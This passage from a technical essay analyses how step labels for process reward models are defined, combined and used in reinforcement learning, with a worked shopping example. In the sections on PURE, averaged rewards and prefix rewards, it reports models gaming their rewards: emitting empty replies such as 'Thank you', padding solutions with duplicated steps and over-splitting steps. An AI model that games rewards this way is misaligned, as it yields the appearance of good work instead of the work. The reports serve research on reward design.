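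They test whether each node's value matches the correct graph and whether it follows from the inputs the model used, even if those were wrong. A node is "fully correct" if it and everything it depends on pass both tests. A "local error" is a wrong calculation from correct inputs, and a "propagation error" is a correct calculation with at least one wrong input. The last class, "restoration error", is a wrong calculation that produces the right value.

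Here is how six versions of step 4 would fare:

| Step 4 as written | Right value? | Right calculation? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 12 + 6 = 28 | yes | yes | fully correct |
| 10 + 12 + 6 = 30 | no | no | local error |
| 10 + 14 + 6 = 30 | no | yes | propagation error |
| 10 + 14 + 6 = 28 | yes | no | restoration error |
| 10 + 14 + 4 = 28 | yes | yes | propagation error |
| 10 + 14 + 6 = 31 | no | no | none |

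In the fourth version, the total of £28 is true but doesn't follow from the three costs. The fifth version, with the two wrong prices that cancel, passes both tests, so a judge has to check the inputs to tell it apart from the first. The sixth version, which starts from a wrong price and also adds wrongly, fits none of the four definitions. Two separate labels would cover it, one for the new mistake and one for the use of a false result.

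In these experiments, when the model multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size it hadn't seen in training, 82.3% of its correct final answers came with at least one error in the graph. Dziri and colleagues suspect memorization, since a model may have seen many products in its training data without seeing the intermediate steps. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones.

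Propagation errors usually outnumbered local errors. One early slip turns every later calculation that uses it into a propagation error, so even a model that almost never miscalculates could show this pattern. Dziri and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that models can perform single steps but can't combine them, but the counts don't establish that. A better measure of single-step skill would be the share of local errors among nodes with correct inputs, which can be calculated only because the classes separate the two kinds of error.

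The method also needs a known algorithm. Dziri and colleagues count any value that doesn't appear in the correct graph as wrong, so a model that used a different but valid method would lose credit.

### Finding inherited errors by following premises

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to ordinary written solutions, which have no correct graph to compare with. Its method, PARC, first has a language model list the premises of each step, the smallest set of earlier statements needed to verify it. Ling and colleagues had the solver cite its own premises in a special format, whereas PARC adds them to a finished solution.

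The model then checks each step twice. In one check, it gets only the step and looks for calculation errors. In the other, it also gets the step's premises, assumes they are true, and judges whether the step follows from them. A step that fails either check has a native error. Finally, a program traces the links between steps. If a step passed both checks but has an incorrect premise, the program labels it an "accumulation error", the paper's term for a propagated error.

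In the shopping chain, step 2 would fail the calculation check. Step 4 would pass both checks, but the program would find its link to step 2 and mark step 4 as an accumulation error. Step 5 uses only step 4, which now counts as incorrect, so step 5 would get the same label. Step 3 uses only the question and would stay correct.

To test the method, Mukherjee and colleagues built a dataset of 607 solutions, including 190 into which GPT-4o had inserted mistakes. By their labels, 764 steps had native errors and 741 were accumulation errors, so almost half of the incorrect steps contained no mistake of their own.

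For comparison, they showed the judge the whole solution so far and asked it to classify the next step directly. The table gives the accuracy (in percent) for each kind of step in solutions to GSM8K problems that ended with a wrong answer. "Reference premises" are the ones in the dataset's own labels.

| Judge and what it saw | Correct steps | Native errors | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
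| Llama 3.1 70B, whole solution so far | 96.8 | 60.9 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises it found itself | 88.8 | 75.3 | 57.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reference premises | 90.2 | 75.3 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o, whole solution so far | 95.8 | 48.2 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o, premises it found itself | 94.2 | 55.1 | 44.9 |
| GPT-4o, reference premises | 96.8 | 60.0 | 41.8 |

Both judges did far better on accumulation errors with PARC. GPT-4o's accuracy on correct steps fell by only 1.6 percentage points, but Llama's fell by 8.0. The drop can be larger on harder problems. For solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset that ended with the right answer, Llama's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 77.9%.

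However, PARC both shows the judge less text and has the program, rather than the judge, decide whether an error is inherited. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes, and the second may explain a lot of the improvement. In the whole-solution test, the judge's instructions were to focus only on whether the current step was valid and to mark it correct unless it found a specific error. A judge that followed those instructions could reasonably mark step 4 correct.

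The error definitions in that prompt also overlapped. A step that "uses a wrong value of a variable" counted as a logical inconsistency, but a step that used a wrong intermediate result counted as an accumulation error. A judge could therefore find the problem in step 4, label it a logical inconsistency, and get no credit. A fairer comparison would show the judge the whole solution, ask only about new mistakes, and have the program follow the links afterward.

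Accuracy on native errors also rose, so the program can't explain all of the improvement. Here too, the judge saw less text and answered narrower questions, and either change could have helped. Catching more native errors also helps catch accumulation errors, because the program can mark a step as inheriting a mistake only if the judge has found the earlier mistake.

Accuracy on accumulation errors was slightly lower with the reference premises than with the premises the judges found themselves, possibly because the judges listed unnecessary premises. On MATH, GPT-4o found 89.8% of the reference premises, but only 69.4% of the premises it listed were in the reference. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that an unnecessary premise does no harm because the judge can still verify the step. However, the premise can also link the step to an earlier wrong one. If a model listed the price of the pens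 as a premise for the price of the rulers, the program would mark step 3 as an accumulation error. Unnecessary premises would also explain why both judges were less accurate on correct steps when they used their own premises.

OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels, and two of the researchers checked about 10% of them. Among 71 samples, they disagreed with 5 of the error labels, or 7%. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 16%. Mistakes at that rate wouldn't explain gains of 30 to 45 points. But o1-preview used the same overlapping definitions as the judges, so the distinction between native and accumulation errors is less certain than the rest of the reference labeling.

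The judges were models from 2024, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with newer ones. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) does reuse PARC's method for finding premises, in a tool called ReasonDiag that helps people inspect long reasoning chains. ReasonDiag checks facts by searching the web and uses a logic solver to test whether each step follows from its premises. In the paper's example, a model gives the Hubble Space Telescope's launch year as 1992 instead of 1990, then calculates 2025 − 1992 to find how many years have passed. The fact checker should reject the date, while the solver should accept the subtraction. A diagram then shows users which later steps relied on the flagged one.

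### Labels that name the source of an error

*AudioProcessBench* labels an inherited error with the type of mistake that started it. Its six error types include the "existence error", in which a model reports a sound that isn't in the recording, and the "reasoning error", in which the model's observations are mostly right but its inference is invalid. A later step is still correct if it only restates or organizes what the model has said so far. If it uses a false claim to advance the argument, it is wrong and takes the type of the original mistake. For example, if a model reports a dog's bark that isn't in the recording and later chooses an answer because of it, both steps are existence errors, even though the second is an inference.

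*AudioProcessBench* labels each incorrect step with an error type, which helps a developer see whether a model needs better audio perception or better reasoning. Of the 9,693 incorrect steps, 32.3% were existence errors and only 8.6% were reasoning errors. But the labels don't distinguish original mistakes from the steps that inherit them, so a type's share depends on how many later steps use such mistakes as well as on how often models make them. PARC has links between steps, which *AudioProcessBench* lacks, so a reader can trace an inherited error back to its source and look up the type there.

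The exception for restatements can be hard to apply. Suppose the shopping chain included the line "So far, the notebooks cost £10, the pens £14 and the rulers £6" just before the total. This line only organizes earlier results, so it should be labeled correct. But the prompt for the AI annotators also defines an error as an incorrect claim that a later step relies on, and the next step could take its numbers from this line. An annotator could therefore defend labeling it correct or incorrect. Separate labels for new and inherited errors leave less room for disagreement, because the line makes no new mistake but does repeat a false result.

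The benchmark's instructions for the models it tests combine even more information in one number. Each model scores every step from −1 to +1, and the score is meant to reflect both the severity of the error and the model's confidence. The suggested score for a propagated error is about −0.6 to −0.8 if the original mistake got −0.8 to −1.0. A score of −0.7 could therefore mean a propagated error, a minor new mistake, or a serious new mistake that the model isn't sure about.

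### Computing the other labels

If an annotator records which earlier steps each step uses and whether it makes a new mistake, a program can work out the rest. For the shopping chain, the full record is:

| Step | Earlier steps used | New mistake? | Uses a false result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notebooks £10 | none | no | no |
| 2. Pens £14 (wrong) | none | yes | no |
| 3. Rulers £6 | none | no | no |
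| 4. Total £30 | 1, 2, 3 | no | yes |
| 5. Change £10 | 4 | no | yes |
| 6. Recheck: pens £12, total £28 | 1, 3 | no | no |
| 7. Change £12 | 6 | no | no |

The program fills in the last column, writing "yes" if the step uses any earlier step that has a "yes" in either of the last two columns.

A step with a "yes" for a new mistake gets a 0 under the conditional rule, and a step with a "yes" in either column gets a 0 under the dependence rule. The position of the first new mistake determines the labels under the other two rules. Researchers could therefore derive all four sets of labels from one record and compare the rules on the same solutions.

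Jia and colleagues label prefixes because, they argue, later steps inherit an error, which makes their individual correctness "ill-defined". Judging from the table, the difficulty seems to come from giving each step only one label. We can clearly answer both whether step 4 adds correctly and whether it uses a false price.

The links also make the labels easier to revise. Suppose a reviewer rereads the problem and finds that pens cost £3.50 each, so £14 was right. The reviewer changes the entry for step 2, and the program clears the inherited errors from steps 4 and 5. Only step 6 needs to be checked again, because it uses the price of a pen directly. It now contains a new mistake, and step 7 inherits it. If the dataset held only dependence labels, someone would have to reread everything after step 2.

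This record is not enough to apply every rule. The *AudioProcessBench* exception also requires the annotator to mark which steps only restate earlier results.

Several recent methods keep part of the record. *STEPS* (2026), a method for training models to reason, prompts an annotator to mark up to three passages that contain "root-cause" errors and to ignore the consequences of those errors. A complete list of root-cause errors would be enough to apply every rule except the dependence rule. But the list may be incomplete, because the prompt limits it to three passages and excludes uncertain cases.

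The PRM in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* estimates separately whether a step breaks valid reasoning and whether it repairs invalid reasoning. This falls short of a double record because the PRM tracks a single state for the whole chain. If step 5 had also subtracted wrongly, the reasoning would have been invalid both before and after it, so the second mistake would barely affect the score. The PRM also has little chance to learn about such mistakes from final outcomes, because training adjusts a step's break probability in proportion to the probability that the reasoning was valid before that step. After an unrepaired error, that probability should be close to zero.

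All of these records depend on identifying the step that introduced the error. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) proposes checking each block of reasoning in two directions, first against the text before it and then as a premise for the next block. If a block passes the first check and fails the second, the mistake could be in either block, or in a smaller step hidden inside one of them. An annotator who blames the later block when the mistake is in the earlier one mislabels both, marking the earlier block as correct and the later block's inherited error as native.

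### What the extra labels cost

PARC needs three model calls per step (one to find the premises and two to check the step), while classifying the step directly needs only one. A seven-step chain like the shopping example therefore takes 21 calls instead of 7, although the checks use shorter prompts.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tried asking about each pair of steps separately. The number of queries grows quickly with this method, from 21 for seven steps to 4,950 for a hundred. It was also less precise. On GSM8K solutions with correct answers, 75% of the premises GPT-4o listed were in the reference, down from 89%, because models tended to include steps that the current step relied on only indirectly.

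The chains in their dataset averaged 7.3 steps and 11.3 premises. A person doing this by hand would have to judge every step and record about 11 links for each solution. I found no published timings, but this is probably slow for long solutions. Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, and four reported trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the reasoning contained self-corrections, branches or later edits. Labels after the first error also matter most for these solutions.

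Annotators could skip much of this work. Steps before the first error can't inherit a false result, so they don't need links, and neither do solutions without errors. After the first error, the annotator could record whether each step uses a result already marked wrong, which takes five yes-or-no answers for the shopping chain. But if a reviewer later changes the label of an early step, the program can't update the rest because it has no links to follow.

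Some of those answers will be uncertain, as with "So £40 is enough". If the dataset had only one dependence label, the annotator would have to guess or drop the step. With two labels, the annotator can write "unclear" for the second and still record that £40 is more than £30.

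## What each labeling rule teaches a process reward model

Training pushes a PRM's score for a step towards the share of similar steps labeled 1. The labeling rule changes that share, so a score of 0.6 can be a warning sign under one rule but normal under another.

Suppose every solution has ten steps, each step has a 10% chance of containing a new mistake regardless of the others, and the model never corrects itself. Under the conditional rule, 90% of the labels are 1s. Under the whole-prefix rule, step t gets a 1 only if the first t steps are all correct, which has probability 0.9ᵗ. This falls from 0.90 at the first step to 0.35 at the tenth, and the average is

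(0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰) / 10 ≈ 0.59

Under the first-error cutoff, a step gets a label only if every earlier step is correct. About 35% of the steps have no label, and 90% of the labels that do exist are 1s. The share under the dependence rule varies with how the steps connect. It is 59% if every step uses the one before it, and 90% if no step uses any other. The table gives the average number of steps per solution:

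| Rule | Labeled 1 | Labeled 0 | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-error cutoff | 5.86 | 0.65 | 3.49 |
| Whole-prefix rule | 5.86 | 4.14 | 0 |
| Dependence rule | 5.86 to 9 | 1 to 4.14 | 0 |
| Conditional rule | 9 | 1 | 0 |

This toy model is close to some real data. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,000 failed solutions from a model in training. On average, the steps before the first error made up 34% of the solution, and 88% of the solutions had at least one such step. The toy model gives 36% and 85% for its flawed solutions. The paper used a PRM to find the errors, so its figures are estimates.

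The whole-prefix rule produces many more zeros, but only about a quarter of them fall on a step with a new mistake. The others train the PRM to keep its score low because of an earlier mistake. Early mistakes also have more influence on training, since a mistake in step 1 produces ten zeros and a mistake in step 10 produces one. A PRM can also reduce its loss by giving later steps lower scores, regardless of what they contain. With conditional labels, this doesn't help in this example, but a PRM that gave every step a high score would be right 90% of the time.

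### Which scores to multiply

Let qₜ be the chance that step t is correct, given that all the earlier steps are. The chance that a whole solution of T steps is correct is then

P(all correct) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds even if the chance of a mistake changes from step to step. In the ten-step example, it gives 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

A PRM trained with the first-error cutoff learns qₜ directly, because it gets a label for step t only if the earlier steps are correct. In fact, adding up the cross-entropy terms for a solution with its first error at step j gives

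−log [ q₁ × … × qⱼ₋₁ × (1 − qⱼ) ]

Gadetsky and colleagues maximize the expression in brackets, which is the probability that the first error is at step j. A PRM trained on conditional labels learns the same qₜ as long as the text contains no earlier error. In both cases, multiplying the scores gives the probability that the whole solution is correct.

A PRM trained on whole-prefix labels instead learns Sₜ, the chance that the first t steps are all correct. Sₜ already equals q₁ × … × qₜ, so multiplying the scores counts every factor except the last more than once. In the ten-step example, the product is 0.9 raised to the power 1 + 2 + … + 10, or 0.9⁵⁵ ≈ 0.003, while the true chance that all ten steps are correct is 0.35.

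The extra factors can also put solutions in the wrong order. Suppose two ten-step solutions each have one step with a 50% chance of being wrong and nine that are certainly right, so both solutions are equally likely to be correct. If the doubtful step comes first, all ten prefix scores are 0.5 and their product is about 0.001. If it comes last, the product is 0.5.

Either kind of score can be converted into the other because qₜ = Sₜ / Sₜ₋₁, but the division becomes unreliable when the scores are small. For example, noise could raise the score from 0.02 to 0.03, which would make qₜ an impossible 150%.

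### Minimum, product, mean and last score

Developers usually combine the step scores in one of four ways. The table shows the results for the ten-step example with a PRM whose scores reflect how often mistakes occur but not which steps contain them. The correct value is 0.35.

| Scores | Minimum | Product | Mean | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional or cutoff (0.90 at every step) | 0.90 | **0.35** | 0.90 | 0.90 |
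| Whole-prefix (0.90 falling to 0.35) | **0.35** | 0.003 | 0.59 | **0.35** |

When each score estimates whether the whole prefix is correct, the last score should equal the minimum, because adding steps can't make a flawed prefix correct. In practice, a PRM scores each prefix separately, so its scores sometimes rise by accident. The last score is then the better choice in principle, because only it is based on the whole solution.

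With conditional scores, the minimum depends only on the weakest step, so it misses how small risks accumulate. It ranks a solution with ten scores of 0.90 above one with nine scores of 0.99 and one of 0.80, although the second is about twice as likely to be correct (0.73 against 0.35). The mean does worse with long solutions, as in the earlier 50-step example. The last score doesn't reflect errors in earlier steps. If the shopping chain stopped at step 5 with change of £10, a perfect conditional PRM would give the last step a 1.

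Multiplying the scores compounds small errors in them. Over 50 steps, scores of 0.99 give a product of 0.61 and scores of 0.95 give 0.08, so a PRM that scores steps slightly too low will reject most long solutions. The minimum is less sensitive to this, which may be why it often works well. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on PRM800K and combined its scores using a soft version of the minimum. Choosing among 1,024 solutions to each problem from the MATH dataset, it picked a correct one 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote.

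The dependence rule works best when the last step's score is used for the whole chain. In the full shopping chain, the last step gets a 1 and the answer is right. If the chain stops at step 5, the last step gets a 0 and the answer is wrong. The minimum and the product of the step scores would reject both versions because of step 2, so someone who only wants the right change would lose a correct answer. However, using the last score requires the final step to depend on everything that matters. If a proof ends with an independent remark, the remark can get a 1 even though the proof fails.

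### Scores after an error that nobody labeled

A PRM trained with the cutoff never gets a label for a step that follows a mistake. It could learn to check whether the newest step contains a mistake, or whether there is a mistake anywhere in the text so far. Both checks fit the training data equally well, because the steps before a labeled step are always correct.

On the shopping chain, however, the two habits lead to different scores from step 3 onward. A PRM with the first habit would score steps 3, 4 and 5 highly, as under the conditional rule, while a PRM with the second would give low scores to everything after step 2, as under the whole-prefix rule. A PRM could also mix the two, depending on how obvious the mistake is or how far back it lies. The training data don't determine which habit a PRM acquires, so two PRMs trained on the same labels could differ.

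Multiplying the step scores mostly avoids this problem. If step 2 scores 0.05, the product can't exceed 0.05, whatever scores follow. Using only the last step's score is much riskier because, in a flawed solution, that step usually falls in the part without labels.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* offers some evidence of how much this matters. The researchers trained an ordinary PRM on step labels from PRM800K and chose solutions by its last score. Averaged over solutions from six models, it picked a correct answer to 69.1% of the MATH500 problems. Two other PRMs, also trained on step labels alone, reached 72.0% and 72.1%; they carry the effect of an early mistake through to the last score. One of the six models was trained to reason at length, so its solutions probably contain more corrections. On these, the ordinary PRM picked a correct answer to 46.0% of the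 problems, compared with 51.6% for picking a solution at random.

The ordinary PRM also did badly at guiding beam search, which relied on the latest score too. Accuracy on MATH500 was between 59.8% and 62.3%, below the 65.8% that the model writing the solutions averaged without search. A second version also learned from final answers, which gave it labels for the last steps of flawed solutions, and it reached about 75%. However, it trained on many more solutions, so the labels after errors may account for only part of the improvement.

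### Building the product into the model

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a PRM around the chain rule. Their method, conditional reward modeling (CRM), has the PRM estimate hₜ, the chance that the solution first enters a "wrong state" at step t, given that it hasn't done so already. The score for the first t steps is

Sₜ = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

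The "conditional" in CRM's name means that all the earlier steps were right, as with the cutoff, so CRM doesn't use the conditional rule. Zhang and colleagues define a wrong state as a point from which the solution can no longer reach the right answer, so a mistake doesn't always lead to one. The shopping chain reaches the right answer despite the mistake in step 2, so it never enters a wrong state.

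Training on solutions with a wrong final answer uses two losses. The first lowers S for the whole solution. The second is the cross-entropy under the first-error cutoff, with the first wrong state in place of the first error. CRM can therefore be seen as a cutoff PRM that also learns from final answers and multiplies its scores both during and after training.

Zhang and colleagues trained CRM and competing methods on the same solutions from Math-Shepherd, a dataset with automatic step labels. When choosing among 128 solutions to each MATH500 problem, CRM was right 56.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for an ordinary PRM. With eight solutions, the ordinary PRM did slightly better, at 54.2% compared with 53.0%. CRM had a clearer advantage in beam search. At the largest search budget, with a 7-billion-parameter PRM, CRM reached 64.1% on MATH500, compared with 60.1% for the ordinary PRM and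 61.1% for the best competing method.

This doesn't show whether the product is better, because the ordinary PRM chose solutions by their minimum score and also trained with a different loss. Multiplying the ordinary PRM's scores would have been a simple way to separate the effect of the product from the effect of the loss.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues removed the loss that depends on the location of the first wrong state. Accuracy with 128 solutions fell from 56.6% to 38.2%, below the 44.8% from majority voting. Restoring the loss for just 10% of the data raised accuracy to 47.6%, and restoring it for half the data raised it to 55.0%. So a model that multiplies its scores still needs to learn where solutions go wrong, and it learned very little about this from final answers alone.

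The paper also presents examples in which CRM's score drops at the first error and stays low, while a rival PRM's score sometimes rises again. The drop shows that CRM found the error. The low scores afterward add no further evidence, because CRM multiplies its previous score by a number no greater than 1 at each step, so the score can never rise.

### What a model gains after a mistake

In reinforcement learning, the scores influence what a model writes next. Suppose a model has just written "The pens cost £14", and each later step earns +1 for a label of 1 and −1 for a label of 0. The table shows the total reward for three ways of continuing, if the PRM reproduces the labels perfectly:

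| Rule | Stop | Three valid steps that use the £14 | Correct the price, then two more correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-prefix rule | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Dependence rule | 0 | −3 | +3 |
| Conditional rule | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| First-error cutoff | 0 | unknown | unknown |

The whole-prefix rule makes stopping the best choice. If a step labeled zero received a reward of 0 instead of −1, all three options would be equally good. The conditional rule rewards correcting the mistake and building on it equally, and gives longer solutions a higher reward. Only the dependence rule favors the correction, but it also rewards unnecessary rechecks of correct prices.

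Only correcting the error leads to the right answer, £12, so a final-answer bonus of 5 would make correcting the best choice under the first three rules in the table. Without that bonus, the best choice depends heavily on how the step rewards are combined.

### Sums and minimums

Reinforcement learning normally gives each step credit for its own reward plus all the later ones. Cheng and colleagues argue that this sum is the main reason models learn to exploit PRMs. In their method, PURE, the credit is the lowest score in the rest of the solution:

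Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, r_T) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Here rₜ is the score of step t and w is the step with the lowest score. In the shopping chain, step 2 should have the lowest score. Steps 1 and 2 share the blame for it, and steps 3 to 7 get no positive or negative credit. That includes both the correction in step 6 and fluent work based on the wrong price.

This way of assigning credit suits a PRM trained with the cutoff fairly well, because it depends only on the lowest score and so leaves out most of the scores for steps the cutoff left unlabeled. It still fails if one of those steps gets the lowest score. It also wrongly gives step 1 the same credit as the mistaken step.

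One of the paper's examples shows how credit under sums differs from credit under a soft minimum. It has three planning steps followed by six calculation steps, and the PRM scored the early steps highly and some of the later ones below zero. With sums, the first planning step gets a credit of +2.54, and the worst later step gets −1.24. A model could raise its reward by planning more and calculating less, as Cheng and colleagues saw in training. With a soft minimum, every step gets a small negative credit, with the largest penalty (−0.32) at what they identify as the first incorrect step. The calculation and its answer, 6 − 5i, look correct to me, so the PRM may have flagged an error that isn't there.

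The PURE experiment compared three models trained on about 8,000 mathematics problems. When credit was the sum of step rewards, training of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed after 25 updates, and its average score on five benchmarks fell from 39.5 before training to around 30 by update 80. When credit was the minimum step reward, training was stable for more than 200 updates and the average reached 49.3. A model rewarded only for correct final answers reached 48.3. The sum and minimum versions used the same PRM, so comparing them gives good evidence that the choice of credit matters.

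The minimum delayed exploitation of the PRM but did not prevent it. At around update 270, the model trained on PRM scores alone began to write empty or irrelevant responses such as "Thank you", an extreme case of the incentive to stop. "Thank you" contains no mistake, and the PRM scores each step without information about whether another step follows.

Adding final-answer rewards for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3. Almost all of the improvement came from AMC23, a set of only 40 problems. On the other four benchmarks, the average was about 46 with these rewards and 45 without them. The evidence for using them is therefore stronger for stability than for accuracy.

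### Logarithms and longer answers

CRM uses a different reward, rₜ = log(1 − hₜ), where hₜ is the chance that step t enters a wrong state. These rewards add up to the logarithm of the whole solution's score, so summing is the right way to combine them here. A step with hₜ = 0.95 gets about −3.0, and a step with hₜ = 0 gets 0. No step can get a positive reward, so a correction can't offset an earlier step's negative reward.

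Although this might seem to encourage short answers, the model that Zhang and colleagues trained kept a stable length and used more expressions such as "wait" and "let's check". The definition of a wrong state may explain this, because a mistake that the model can still correct doesn't have to be penalized, so there may be no loss to recover. But counting expressions is a crude measure of self-correction, because the list includes "however" and "alternatively", and a model can write "wait" without fixing anything.

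With no reward for final answers, CRM reached 77.8% on MATH500, compared with 71.6% for an ordinary PRM and 76.0% for PURE. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, CRM solved 13, the ordinary PRM 3, and PURE 8. The models trained with the ordinary PRM drifted into long, repetitive text while their rewards rose, as we would expect when training rewards every plausible step.

The rewards had to match the scores for CRM to work. When Zhang and colleagues used 1 − hₜ instead of its logarithm, accuracy on MATH500 fell to 71.4%. Taking the logarithm of the ordinary PRM's scores also gave 71.4%. In both cases the answers became very short. Short answers make sense with the logarithm of the ordinary scores, because every extra step lowers the total reward. They are harder to explain with 1 − hₜ, because every extra step raises it. The model might have written many tiny steps, but the paper doesn't report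 how many it wrote.

CRM also did less well in a test by other researchers. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, a model trained with a version of CRM that also learned from outcome labels averaged 61.1% on six benchmarks, below the 63.0% of a model trained with final-answer rewards alone. The test used PRM scores only when all the sampled answers to a problem were wrong, and used them directly as rewards, without the logarithm. Training with an ordinary PRM gave 59.0%, slightly below the 59.2% of the model before training.

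### Rewarding only the steps before the error

Liu and colleagues discard the PRM's scores for steps after the first error. Their method uses the PRM only to find the first error, which is the task that benchmarks test, and only in solutions with a wrong final answer.

If a solution reaches the right answer, every step gets a reward of 1, even if the solution contains a mistake. In a failed solution, the steps before the first error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. The method then subtracts the average reward for that problem, so the later steps of a failed solution usually end up with a negative reward. If the shopping chain ended at step 5, step 1 would get 0.5 and the other steps would get 0. The full chain reaches the right answer, so all its steps would get 1. After a mistake, the model is therefore rewarded only if it reaches the right answer, not for continuing fluently or for attempting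 a correction that fails.

The researchers compared this with three other rewards. The table gives average accuracy (in percent) on eight mathematics benchmarks:

| Starting model | Final answer only | Final answer and average PRM score | Share of steps before the error, for the whole solution | Reward only for steps before the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 35.4 |
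| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 39.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 |

The last two columns are the most informative. Both rewards depend on where the first error is, but one gives the same credit to the whole failed solution, including the error, and the other gives it only to the part before the error. The second did better by 1.7 to 3.0 points. For all three models, averaging the PRM's scores did worse than not using the PRM. This may be because the average includes scores after the first error, but noise in the other scores could also be responsible.

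Liu and colleagues also tried to show that the correct beginning of a failed solution is worth keeping. On 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, a model failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct beginning of a failed attempt. However, the model got 32 new attempts from each beginning, or up to about 1,000 per problem, so some of those successes might have come from the extra attempts alone.

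The first version of Liu and colleagues' reward led the model to divide its work into smaller steps. A step that set up an equation correctly but solved it wrongly earned nothing, but if the model split that step in two, it could earn a reward for the setup. Short steps help an annotator label more precisely, but the model kept splitting until its answers were needlessly detailed. Liu and colleagues reduced this by withholding the reward from the last part of the solution's correct beginning, over a length equal to that of the question. They acknowledge that this length is unlikely to be best in every case.

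### Padding under an averaged reward

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, tested something close to absolute correctness. They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K problems and rewarded it for the share of its steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution. In the shopping problem, a total of £30 wouldn't match, but a corrected total of £28 would. They also penalized solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

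The model trained on this reward answered 63.7% of the test problems correctly, compared with 53.8% for a model rewarded only for final answers. However, its solutions were longer, differing from the reference by an average of 6.5 steps, compared with 3.6 for the other model. On a sample of 45 problems, 22% of its solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% of the other model's. The last two comparisons come from the paper's results table and are the opposite of those in its abstract.

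Because the reward is a mean, adding steps that are certain to match can raise it. A solution with one correct step and one mistake scores 50%, and repeating the correct step twice raises that to 75%, as long as the repetitions count and the solution stays under the length limit. The researchers saw duplicated steps. When 10% of the reward depended on the final answer, the difference in length fell to 3.5 steps and the share of well-formed solutions rose to 60%, while accuracy fell only to 61.1%. The sample was small, but the increase from 10 well-formed solutions to 27 is probably too large to be due to chance.

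### A test of the rules themselves

None of these experiments compares labeling rules directly. CRM changes the loss and the way scores combine, PURE changes how credit is assigned, and *Save the Good Prefix* uses an existing PRM. I found no study that trains PRMs on the same solutions and annotator judgments while changing only the rule for steps after the first error. One may exist, perhaps as a small part of a paper about something else. In the closest experiment, Yang and colleagues removed the labels after the first error, but this compares the dependence rule only with having no labels on those steps.

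A fair comparison must also combine each PRM's scores in the way that suits its labels. If researchers chose solutions by the last step's score, the conditional rule would do badly because that score doesn't reflect earlier mistakes. If they used the product of the step scores, the whole-prefix rule would lose accuracy because the product would count the same mistake several times. Either result could be mistaken for an effect of the labels when the method of combining scores caused it.

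## How mistakes spread when one judgement relies on another

A fair comparison of the labeling rules would also have to account for the verifier's mistakes, because the same mistake can make more labels wrong under one rule than under another. An absolute label depends on earlier judgements. To label the change in step 5 of the shopping chain, an annotator relies on verdicts about the notebooks, pens, rulers and total. If one of those verdicts is wrong, the label for the change can be wrong too, even if the annotator checked the subtraction correctly.

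Suppose a solution has ten steps, each using the one before. A verifier judges whether each step follows from its premises, and each verdict has an independent 95% chance of being right. A program then gives a step an absolute label of 1 only if the verifier passed that step and every step before it.

If the solution is fully correct, the last step's conditional label is right 95% of the time. Its absolute label is right only if the verifier passes all ten steps, which has probability

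0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

When the verifier wrongly marks a step as incorrect, every later step also gets an absolute label of incorrect. The verifier makes an average of 0.5 mistakes per solution, which leads to 0.5 wrong conditional labels but 2.4 wrong absolute labels.

Mistakes spread less in chains that branch. The absolute label for the correct final answer in the shopping chain relies on four verdicts (steps 1, 3, 6 and 7), so it would be right 81% of the time. The label for the price of the rulers relies on one verdict, so it would be right 95% of the time.

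Missed errors spread as well. Take a lenient verifier that misses 40% of errors and raises false alarms on only 2% of sound steps. If the first step of the ten-step chain is wrong, the last step still gets a 1 whenever the verifier misses the error and then raises no false alarm:

0.4 × 0.98⁹ ≈ 0.33

The table shows how often the last step's absolute label is right:

| Verifier | Fully correct chain | Error in the first step |
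|---|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time | 60% | 97% |
| Misses 40% of errors, 2% false alarms | 82% | 67% |

The first verifier does well on the flawed chain partly because it has ten chances to reject a step, and any rejection gives the last step the right label. If it misses the error in step 1 but wrongly rejects a sound inference in step 6, the labels from step 6 onward are right by accident.

Real verifiers don't make mistakes independently. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's solutions. The models rejected more correct solutions when the problems were hard, and missed more errors when the solutions came from stronger models. They judged whole solutions, but if the same pattern holds for steps, false alarms will cluster in hard problems.

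Fewer correct solutions get a false alarm when the verifier's mistakes cluster in certain problems. Suppose the verifier is right about 99% of steps in easy problems and 91% in hard ones, with equal numbers of each. The last absolute label of a correct ten-step solution is then right 90% of the time for easy problems and 39% for hard ones. The average is 65%, slightly better than the 60% expected if the verifier were right about 95% of steps in every problem. But most of the false alarms occur on hard problems, for which correct solutions are already scarce.

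### Labels that are wrong together

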